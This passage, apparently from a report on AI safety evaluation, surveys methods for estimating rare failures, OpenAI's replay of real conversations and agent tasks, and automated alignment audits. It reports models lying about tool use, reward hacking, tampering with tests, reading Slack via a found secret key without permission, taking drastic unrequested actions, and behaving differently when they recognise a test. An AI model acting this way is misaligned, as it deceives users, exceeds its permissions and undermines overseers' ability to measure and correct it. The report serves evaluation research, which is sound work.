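Logit path extrapolation also uses a less safe variant, but it needs no weights. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method blends the scores of the tested model and the variant:

blended score = α × (tested model's score) + (1 − α) × (variant's score)

The blend is the variant when α is 0 and the tested model when α is 1. The evaluator measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are common enough to count, then extends the trend to α = 1. The trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale when the failure rate is below 50%.

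Suppose 10% of answers fail at α = 0.6 and 1% fail at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each step of 0.1, so the estimate for the tested model is 1 in 100,000. The method also magnifies noise. With 100 rollouts at α = 0.7, the evaluator expects one failure but could easily see two. The measured 2% would make the line less steep and raise the estimate to 16 in 100,000. The actual method reduces this problem by fitting more points.

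A test on Qwen 3 4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, used 20 million rollouts as ground truth, with 100,000 for each of 200 harmful prompts. Among the prompts on which the model had never complied in 100 rollouts, the task was to identify those on which it complied at least once in 100,000. Logit path extrapolation matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it also beat importance sampling.

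The 30-fold saving applies to sorting prompts into riskier and safer ones, which is easier than estimating how risky each one is. The ground truth also can't reliably identify prompts that fail once in a million rollouts. Such a prompt has only about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 100,000 rollouts, so most of them would count as safe.

The method relies on the line staying straight all the way to the tested model. That straightness has been observed, but no theory explains it, and it might not hold for other models or other kinds of failure. The method also relies on the two models failing in similar ways. If the tested model has a rare failure that the variant doesn't share, that failure won't become more common in the blend, and the estimate from the line won't include it.

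### Splitting a rare event into steps

Multilevel estimation can do without a second model. It breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If reaching the final level L_K requires passing every earlier one, then

P(L_K) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(L_K given L_(K−1))

If one in ten samples passes each of six stages, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. The evaluator starts with, say, 1,000 samples, discards those that fail the first stage, makes varied copies of the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and repeats the process for the next stage. In the ideal case, six rounds of 1,000 samples estimate the rate with a standard error of about 23% of its value. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million rollouts to achieve the same precision.

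The method needs a score that rises as a sample gets closer to failing. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses the severity of a model's behaviour as the score and works through sets of prompts and answers of increasing severity. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, and it gives the evaluator examples of near misses as well as an estimate of the failure rate.

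Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel estimation to the internal activity of small models like those of Wu and Hilton. Their method was more accurate than the best rival method on the one-layer and four-layer models when errors in either direction counted about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the rival could score better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release may well prefer a method that overestimates the risk.

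Liu and colleagues use a related method, the weighted ensemble, which physicists first developed to simulate proteins. The model under test writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones. It adjusts the weight of each remaining answer so that copying and dropping don't bias the estimate. For example, if 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers seem most likely to fail, together they represent 1% of the probability. If the method turns them into 500 copies, each copy represents 0.002%, so five failures among them add only 0.01% to the estimate.

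Bad grouping can make the method less efficient than plain sampling, though it doesn't bias the result. On one prompt for a small story-writing model, where toxic stories had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that grouped unfinished stories by their toxicity so far was less than half as efficient as plain sampling, because the opening of a story is a poor predictor of how it will end.

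Liu and colleagues ran Angell and colleagues' method and the guided sampling introduced in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) on the same prompt. Both methods' estimates varied more between runs than estimates from plain sampling should with the same number of samples. This casts some doubt on whether a 10- to 20-fold gain carries over to new settings, although Liu and colleagues developed a competing method and their comparison covers few prompts.

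The weighted ensemble can also remain more accurate when evaluators widen their definition of a failure after seeing the first results, as they often do. When Liu and colleagues did this on another prompt, the best weighted-ensemble estimates stayed within about 3% of the reference, while those from the two other methods were about 60% too low. Those methods had steered their samples towards the original definition and rarely produced the newly included cases.

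### Why long rollouts break the weights

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short outputs. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, Yang and colleagues went up to 50, and Angell and colleagues used single answers from models that don't reason before they reply. Computing cost is one reason, but importance sampling also has a mathematical problem with length. A model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an output is a product of ratios, one for each token:

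weight = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p_L/q_L)

Small differences between the models compound. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with standard deviation s. After L tokens, the logarithm of the weight has standard deviation s√L, and about e^(s²L) weighted failures provide as much information as one failure would with equal weights. The table uses s = 0.1, which means the two models typically differ by about 10% on each token.

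| Tokens in the output | Weighted failures that equal one failure with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 50,000 | about 10²¹⁷ |

The last row is the amount of text the agent writes in the 100-step example. Text from tools and users doesn't add to the problem, because it is equally likely whichever model is acting. Hidden reasoning does add to it, even if the judge reads only the final answer, because the weight has to include every token of the reasoning that led to that answer, as in Angell and colleagues' formula for reasoning models.

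An evaluator can reduce this problem by using the variant for only part of the output. In some settings, Angell and colleagues let the variant write the first few tokens and then switched back to the tested model, so the ratio for every later token is exactly 1. In a long agent run, the evaluator would have to know which few steps matter, and a failure that builds up slowly may have no such steps.

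Evaluators also can't easily tell from the weights when the estimate is wrong. They usually check whether a few samples dominate it, but Yang and colleagues point out that this check can pass even when the variant has missed an entire route to failure, because a sample that never appeared can't have a large weight. Longer rollouts have more routes that the variant could miss.

### What this leaves unmeasured for agents

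None of these studies estimated a one-in-a-million failure in a long agent rollout. Yang and colleagues cite agents that delete databases or leak data as motivation, but their tests concern words in short texts. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. Their worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that a model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do with real tools.

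Methods that don't use token-by-token weights look more promising for agents. Logit path extrapolation needs only a pass or fail result for each rollout, however long it is. At $10 per rollout, running 100 rollouts on each of ten blends of the model and a less safe variant would cost $10,000, compared with $30 million for three million plain rollouts. But this would cover only one scenario, and the less safe variant may take a completely different path through a long task, in which case there is no reason to expect the straight-line extrapolation to hold.

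The weighted ensemble always uses the tested model, so it avoids this mismatch. To apply it to an agent, the evaluator would have to copy the agent's whole environment at each pause, including files and running programs, and recognise early which rollouts are likely to fail. The story-writing test shows how hard it can be to recognise them early, even in a few sentences of text.

Forecasting from the riskiest scenarios would require repeated rollouts of each one. Running 100 rollouts of each of 1,000 scenarios would cost $1 million at $10 per rollout. The method would also need at least a few scenarios where failures are common enough to show up in 100 rollouts.

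More efficient estimation alone may not make these measurements affordable. Even if the 800-fold gain carried over to agents, measuring a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10% would take 125,000 rollouts, or $1.25 million at $10 each. With a 20-fold gain, it would cost $50 million. A budget of $10,000 buys 1,000 rollouts at that price, which can at best rule out failure rates above 3 in 1,000. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still have 3,000 failures a day.

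## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: replaying 1.3 million conversations

A developer with millions of users already has a large supply of realistic test conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI replays old ChatGPT conversations with a model it hasn't released yet. OpenAI uses this method, which it calls Deployment Simulation, to forecast how often the new model will misbehave once people use it.

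### How a replay works

Suppose a user exchanged several messages with GPT-5.2 and then asked it to add up some expenses. The evaluators remove identifying details and keep only the prefix, the conversation up to and including that request. They then have the candidate model, say GPT-5.4, answer in place of GPT-5.2. They randomly choose where to cut each conversation, so each kind of request appears about as often in the test as in real use.

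A judge model then grades the new reply, and only that reply, for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool. If the judge flags K of N replies, the forecast is

rate per 100,000 turns = 100,000 × (K + ½) / (N + 1)

The added half keeps the forecast above zero when the judge flags nothing. With 50 flags in 200,000 replies, the rate is about 25 per 100,000. A separate automated audit searches the replies for misbehaviour that isn't on the list. After release, the same judge grades real conversations with the new model, so the group can check its forecasts.

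The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. It covers August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. No single forecast replayed all 1.3 million conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations and were compared with the real rates in GPT-5.4's own traffic.

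### What a replay costs

Williams and colleagues don't report a cost, but list prices allow a rough estimate. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, reading a prefix of 5,000 tokens costs 4 cents and generating a reply of 1,000 tokens, including thinking, costs another 4, so 200,000 replays would cost $16,000. If the evaluators had to generate the whole conversation instead of replaying a recorded one, nine earlier replies of the same length would add 36 cents of output to each rollout, and another model would have to play the user.

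Grading the replies could cost more than generating them. The judge has a separate prompt for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. If it ran all 20 on every reply and wrote 500 tokens for each, at the same prices, its output would cost 40 cents per reply, or $80,000 for 200,000 replies. A cheaper judge, or one prompt that covers several categories, would reduce this cost.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the remaining effort as one-time infrastructure work. Evaluators can then reuse the prefixes and judge prompts, and cover more situations by using more computation instead of writing more tests.

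Unlike most short rollouts, a replay can also reveal a failure that appears only late in a conversation, because it can start at the fortieth message and still use little compute. But it tests only the next reply, so it misses failures that develop over several more exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

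### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, which means that for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The paper's category results for GPT-5.4 give about the same median. However, they also give a median error of about 1.5 for the naive forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The median is therefore little evidence that the simulation adds anything. Individual categories are more informative:

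| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the naive forecast would have missed. It also predicted that the rates of fabricated facts and calculator hacking would fall sharply, but they rose.

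Williams and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses. After GPT-5.4's release, they improved the simulation and revised the forecasts before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The revised forecasts beat the naive forecast in 11 of 20 categories but were no better on average. They did better where behaviour had changed, coming closer than the naive forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

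The group also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test made of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Over three releases, rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 out of 27 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The simulation is probably better at predicting these changes, but the headline percentages come from very few cases.

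To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Users and requests were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in the rates had to come mainly from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference.

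OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, repeated the check by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the quality of the simulation, since the error of a real forecast also depends on changes in what users ask. OpenAI had made forecasts for GPT-5.5 too, but it later changed the simulation too much to check them fairly. The best check of the method's forecasts so far is still the one for GPT-5.4.

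### Calculator hacking

Unlike earlier models, GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking. It is the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases.

When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found calculator hacking. The method would therefore have caught the behaviour before release, although it didn't do so at the time. The result is still useful because replaying prefixes from GPT-5 conversations brought out a behaviour that those conversations didn't contain, without anyone having to think of it in advance and write a test.

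This is limited evidence that the audit would find other new problems, because there was only one such behaviour to find and it was fairly common. Finding a behaviour is also easier than measuring it, as the 21-fold error for GPT-5.4 shows.

### The rarest behaviour a replay can measure

OpenAI gives 1 in 200,000 as the lowest frequency that its experiments could be expected to measure, which is one flag in a sample of 200,000 replies. But a behaviour that occurs at that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. By the rule of three, a behaviour must occur about once in 67,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

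Noticing an unfamiliar behaviour takes more than one example, so Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will find a new type of behaviour if it occurs at least ten times. They also want at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new types. Each type must then be common enough to occur about 20 times on average, so that its actual count rarely falls below ten. In the 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, that means a rate of about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. The table applies the same reasoning to other sample sizes.

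| Replies | 95% chance of at least one example | Audit should notice a new type | Standard error is 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 233,000 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 1.3 million | 1 in 433,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 13,000 |

The judge's mistakes matter more for rarer behaviours. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 20,000, a behaviour that never happens will appear to occur 5 times per 100,000 turns, which is higher than GPT-5.4's measured rate for extremism.

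OpenAI says targeted tests remain better for failures that are rare but severe. An evaluator worried that a model might help someone make a biological weapon can write a thousand requests for that help, whereas a random sample of conversations may contain none. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. A 95% chance of seeing it would require 30 million replays, which would cost $2.4 million at 8 cents each, before grading.

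Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, much like the methods for one-in-a-million failures. That wouldn't help with risks from a new ability. If a new model can use a tool its predecessor lacked, the old conversations contain few requests that would lead it to misuse that tool.

### Replaying agents with simulated tools

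Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on what their tools return. A coding agent may read files, run tests and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the replay, the files have changed and some of the services may be gone. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the evaluation is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes a plausible result. It can consult the original run, which often contains the same command and its real output. It can also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and it has a database of past tool results and read-only access to some network services.

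The group tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To measure realism, they showed another model two endings of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The later system cards, which used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol for this comparison, report about 42%, so the simulations still differ somewhat from real runs.

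The number of agent replays is of the same order as the number of chat replays, but each takes far more work. A chat reply usually needs one call to the candidate model, or a few if it searches the web. An agent that uses tools 20 times in a turn needs 21 calls, and the simulator may need another 20. At the 8 cents per call assumed earlier, those 41 calls cost $3.28, about 40 times as much as a one-call chat reply. The evaluators also need to restore the code for every task, so they can use only tasks for which OpenAI kept a full copy of it.

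The replay is still cheaper than doing the whole task again, because the agent regenerates only its last turn. This allows a number of agent rollouts that few other evaluations reach. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, a total of 108,436 rollouts. At $3.28 each, they would cost about $356,000.

The judge looked for actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or bypassing a security control. It flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the two models were equally likely to take such actions. A thousand rollouts per model would have produced about one flag between the two models for every 500 tasks tested, far too few to compare them.

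In one of the flagged runs, a user had asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission. Neither model received a flag of the highest severity, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With 54,218 runs, this puts the rate of such flags below about 1 in 18,000, at least for the last turn of this kind of task.

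Some evidence suggests that agent replays predict real behaviour. Replays indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. But some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was not a pure forecast.

### Do models recognise the replays?

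If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than in real use. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model to classify each conversation as real or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

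| | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 could hardly distinguish replays from real use, but it recognised almost every item in the ordinary tests as a test. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Replays mostly lack these signs because real users wrote the requests.

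Agent replays contain more clues that they are simulated. In the Codex simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on the test with real and simulated endings, because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. That mixture can't explain the difference between the two replayed models, though, since both received the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra may be better at detecting simulated tools, or its reasoning may mention tests more often, including in real use.

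When OpenAI removed the runs in which either model showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that the model behaved better only because it thought it was being tested, but the filter couldn't catch awareness that the model left out of its written reasoning. The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The judge relied on that reasoning, so it may have missed more of GPT-6 Astra's failures, though actions like deleting data are visible without it. The problem may be growing, since thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

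### The same test with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the chat test with WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. The group replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the rates in real use.

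Predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. When the group used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Old public conversations can therefore be used to roughly estimate how common a failure is, but they are a weak basis for judging which of two similar models is safer.

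In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. They found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the WildChat test at a rate similar to that in real use, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

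An outside group could afford this. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, so the prefixes are mostly short. A reply from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4.8 cents with 1,000 tokens read and 1,000 written, so 100,000 replies cost $4,800 before grading. Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which makes some kinds of dishonesty harder to judge. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

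Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which don't share their private data. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, a tool for automated alignment audits, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. An OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models, and the group's check with a different judge doesn't rule this out, because that judge was also from OpenAI.

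WildChat works much less well for agent behaviour. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. The dataset contains few long tasks or tool calls, and outside evaluators have no public collection of agent runs checked against real use in the same way.

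## Automated alignment audits: paying for more realistic tests

A replay can only test a model in situations that users have already created. An automated alignment audit uses a second model to create others, such as a chance to cover up a mistake. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for such audits. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it too.

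### Three models in every rollout

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. One of Petri's seeds describes a user who believes a doctor is poisoning them through a hospital drip. A model called the auditor chooses the illness, writes the user's messages and reads the replies from the target, the model under test. If the target calls a tool, the auditor invents the result. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach, which starts a new branch of the conversation. At the end, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it on dozens of behaviours, such as encouraging delusions.

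The evaluator therefore pays for three models. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor typically uses the most tokens because it sees the whole conversation and reasons about its next move at every turn. The judge reads the transcript only once.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that audits of up to 30 turns cost an average of $0.83 to $1.53 before grading, depending on the target. Petri's built-in grading added only a few per cent.

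At that price, developers can run many audits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports 362 per model, from 181 seeds and two auditors, which would cost $300 to $550. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 investigations per model, drawn from about 2,100 scenarios. These would cost $3,400 to $6,300 at the same prices, but that estimate is probably far too low because one investigation can contain dozens of conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran audits of 235 turns, typically with five to nine branches, which cost $25 to $44 each. At those prices, 4,100 investigations would cost $102,000 to $180,000.

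### An error that every audit shares

The target may notice that the situation is invented, for example because the user behaves implausibly or one tool result contradicts another. Anthropic warns that it may then act more cautiously. If this happens in most audits, running more of them won't remove the resulting error, just as more rollouts can't correct for a token cap that is too low.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also measure a realism win rate, because a target may suspect a test without mentioning it. A copy of the target compares a transcript from an audit with one from real use, and the win rate is how often it picks the audit as more realistic (50% if it is guessing). OpenAI used a similar test for its simulated tools. A low win rate probably overstates the problem, because a model may be able to tell the transcripts apart when asked and still suspect nothing during an audit.

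Petri 2.0 includes a fairly cheap remedy, a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Together with more carefully written seeds, this cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. But the rewritten scenarios also hid opportunities for misbehaviour among so much ordinary material that some models missed them.

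### Refining every action

Ahlqvist and colleagues spend much more on each action. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor first drafts the next message or tool result. A copy of the target model reads the draft and identifies what makes it look like part of a test, such as an error log that is too tidy. The auditor rewrites the draft, and another copy of the target picks the version that looks more like real use. The auditor then revises that version again. Four of these chains run in parallel, and their results compete in a knockout.

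With N chains and I rounds of critique, one turn of the audit takes

N(1 + I) drafts + N × I critiques + [N(1 + I) − 1] comparisons + 1 reply from the target

Four chains and two rounds require 12 + 8 + 11 + 1 = 32 model calls, compared with two in an ordinary audit.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, refined audit | Cost, ordinary audit | Cost, refined audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
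| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The cost rose 18- to 29-fold, more than the 16-fold increase in calls, probably in part because the refined audits also ran longer. All four win rates improved but remained far below 50%.

The refined costs in the table are estimates of what the method should cost. The group paid about twice as much for the audits of Sonnet 4.6 because of a caching mistake. Each comparison contained the shared conversation followed by two drafts, and the software cached all of it as one block. The drafts changed every time, so later calls could never reuse the block, and the group paid the 25% surcharge for storage without the discount for re-reading. Caching only the shared conversation would fix this. The target's own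 cache also tended to expire, because refining an action often took longer than five minutes.

Critique did more for realism than extra drafts. With 16 rounds of critique in a single chain, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 34%, while parallel drafts without critique barely changed it. But each round also tends to move the auditor away from what it was supposed to test. A score for how closely the audit followed its seed fell from 0.89 to 0.79 over those 16 rounds. With GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with only the standard four chains and two rounds. The realism gains persisted among audits that stayed close to their seeds, so drift doesn't explain the gains.

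Refinement also changed how the targets behaved. Across 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 scored similarly for concerning behaviour in ordinary audits, at 0.23 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In refined audits, Sonnet 4.6's score rose to about 0.35, while GPT-5.5's fell. Ordinary audits often stated a harmful aim openly, and Sonnet 4.6 refused, but it was more likely to go along when the harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's score in ordinary audits had come largely from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and refined audits rarely provoked these.

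Anthropic and Meridian Labs both recommend using audit scores mainly to compare models, since the absolute values depend on the choice of scenarios. Comparisons are safe if unrealistic tests distort every model's score equally, but here the scores moved in opposite directions. However, the refined audits also posed subtler requests, so it's unclear how much of the change came from models recognising a test.

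### The same money spent on longer audits

An evaluator could instead spend the extra money on giving the auditor more turns. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this by raising the limit from 30 turns to 235 and scoring every branch separately. These audits cost 1.1 to 1.3 times as much as refined audits are expected to cost.

For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 9% for an ordinary audit and 28% for a refined one on the same scenarios. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the most realistic branch was about as easy to recognise as an ordinary audit. The researchers chose the most realistic branch using one set of real transcripts and measured its win rate on another, so that a branch that had won by luck would not look more realistic than it was.

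Longer audits were better at provoking bad behaviour. For all three models, the most concerning branch scored higher than the refined audit. Part of this advantage came from later branches that had drifted from the seed. Among branches that stayed close to it, the most concerning one for Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.36, almost the same as the refined audit's 0.35. Ahlqvist and colleagues still recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and refined ones for evaluators who worry that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

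Checking an audit's realism by comparing it with 40 real transcripts cost about $10 in the main experiment, several times the price of an ordinary audit. The whole study used about $200,000 of model calls at list prices, nearly half of it on these comparisons. Anthropic supplied most of the computing.

### Better materials

An auditor that has to invent a company's software will probably make it too simple. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a folder of real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and codebases. In each audit, the target model had to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Across 50 audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

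The judge that compared the transcripts flagged the audit as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

This improvement doesn't require dozens of calls per turn. Someone has to collect the materials, but every later audit can use them. If collecting them takes an engineer a week at $120 an hour, it costs $4,800. Refining an audit of Sonnet 4.6 adds about $18, so the materials would become cheaper after about 260 audits, ignoring the cost of the tokens the auditor uses to read them.

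The gain depends on the test. Kissane and colleagues found that example messages from real users did little to improve chat audits. When Ahlqvist and colleagues tried the same kind of materials in coding audits of GPT-5.5, the win rate stayed at or below 1%. Running the target inside the real scaffold that its developer provides, such as Claude Code or Codex, worked better, raising the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Adding four rounds of critique brought GPT-5.5 to 9%. In a high-stakes scenario, Kissane and colleagues found that real materials helped little because the situation itself looked like a test.

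More realistic audits may also produce the same result as before. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests. This is some evidence that the original audits were good enough for this question. But with 50 audits per condition, they could have missed a change of nearly 20 percentage points if the rate was near 50%.

### How many audits to give up

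For Sonnet 4.6, one refined audit costs as much as 21 ordinary ones. A budget of $3,800 buys about 4,100 ordinary audits or 200 refined ones. If none of the audits finds a particular failure, the ordinary ones rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,400, and the refined ones rule out a rate above about 1 in 67. But the 1 in 1,400 limit only describes behaviour in ordinary audits, and the rate in real use could be higher.

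Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on the size of the shared error. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of some kind, in 6% of ordinary audits and in 8% of refined ones. These rates are invented, because neither study measured behaviour in real use. The table combines the shared error with the standard error, as in the earlier calculation for token caps.

| Budget | Ordinary audits | Typical error | Refined audits | Typical error |
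|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 215 | 4.3 points | 10 | 8.8 points |
| $1,000 | 1,075 | 4.1 points | 52 | 4.3 points |
| $5,000 | 5,376 | 4.0 points | 260 | 2.6 points |

Refined audits become the better choice at a budget of about $1,100. A smaller budget buys too few of them for a precise estimate. Above $1,100, extra ordinary audits barely improve the estimate because nearly all of their error is shared. If the shared errors were much smaller, with rates of 9% in ordinary audits and 9.5% in refined ones, the threshold would rise to about $21,000.

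The calculation assumes that every audit tests a new scenario, which overstates the value of ordinary audits. Running Petri's 181 seeds once costs about $170, and after that the evaluator has to write more seeds or pay for repeats. Refining all 181 seeds costs about $3,500. An evaluator who has already run every scenario a few times therefore loses little by spending the rest of the budget on making the scenarios more realistic.

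Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest refining only a few crucial turns, but they haven't tested this. If an evaluator refined five of 30 turns and every turn cost the same, an audit of Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $4. The same budget would then buy about a quarter as many audits as it would without refinement, instead of a twenty-first. The actual cost would probably be higher, because the crucial turns often come late, when the conversation is long.

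An evaluator can also test whether realism matters before paying to refine every scenario. Refining a random 50 scenarios costs about $960 for Sonnet 4.6. If the scores barely differ from those of ordinary audits of the same scenarios, there is less reason to refine the rest. However, fifty audits would reveal only a large difference and provide little evidence about rare behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of investigations, and the added cost of refinement reduces the number an evaluator can afford.
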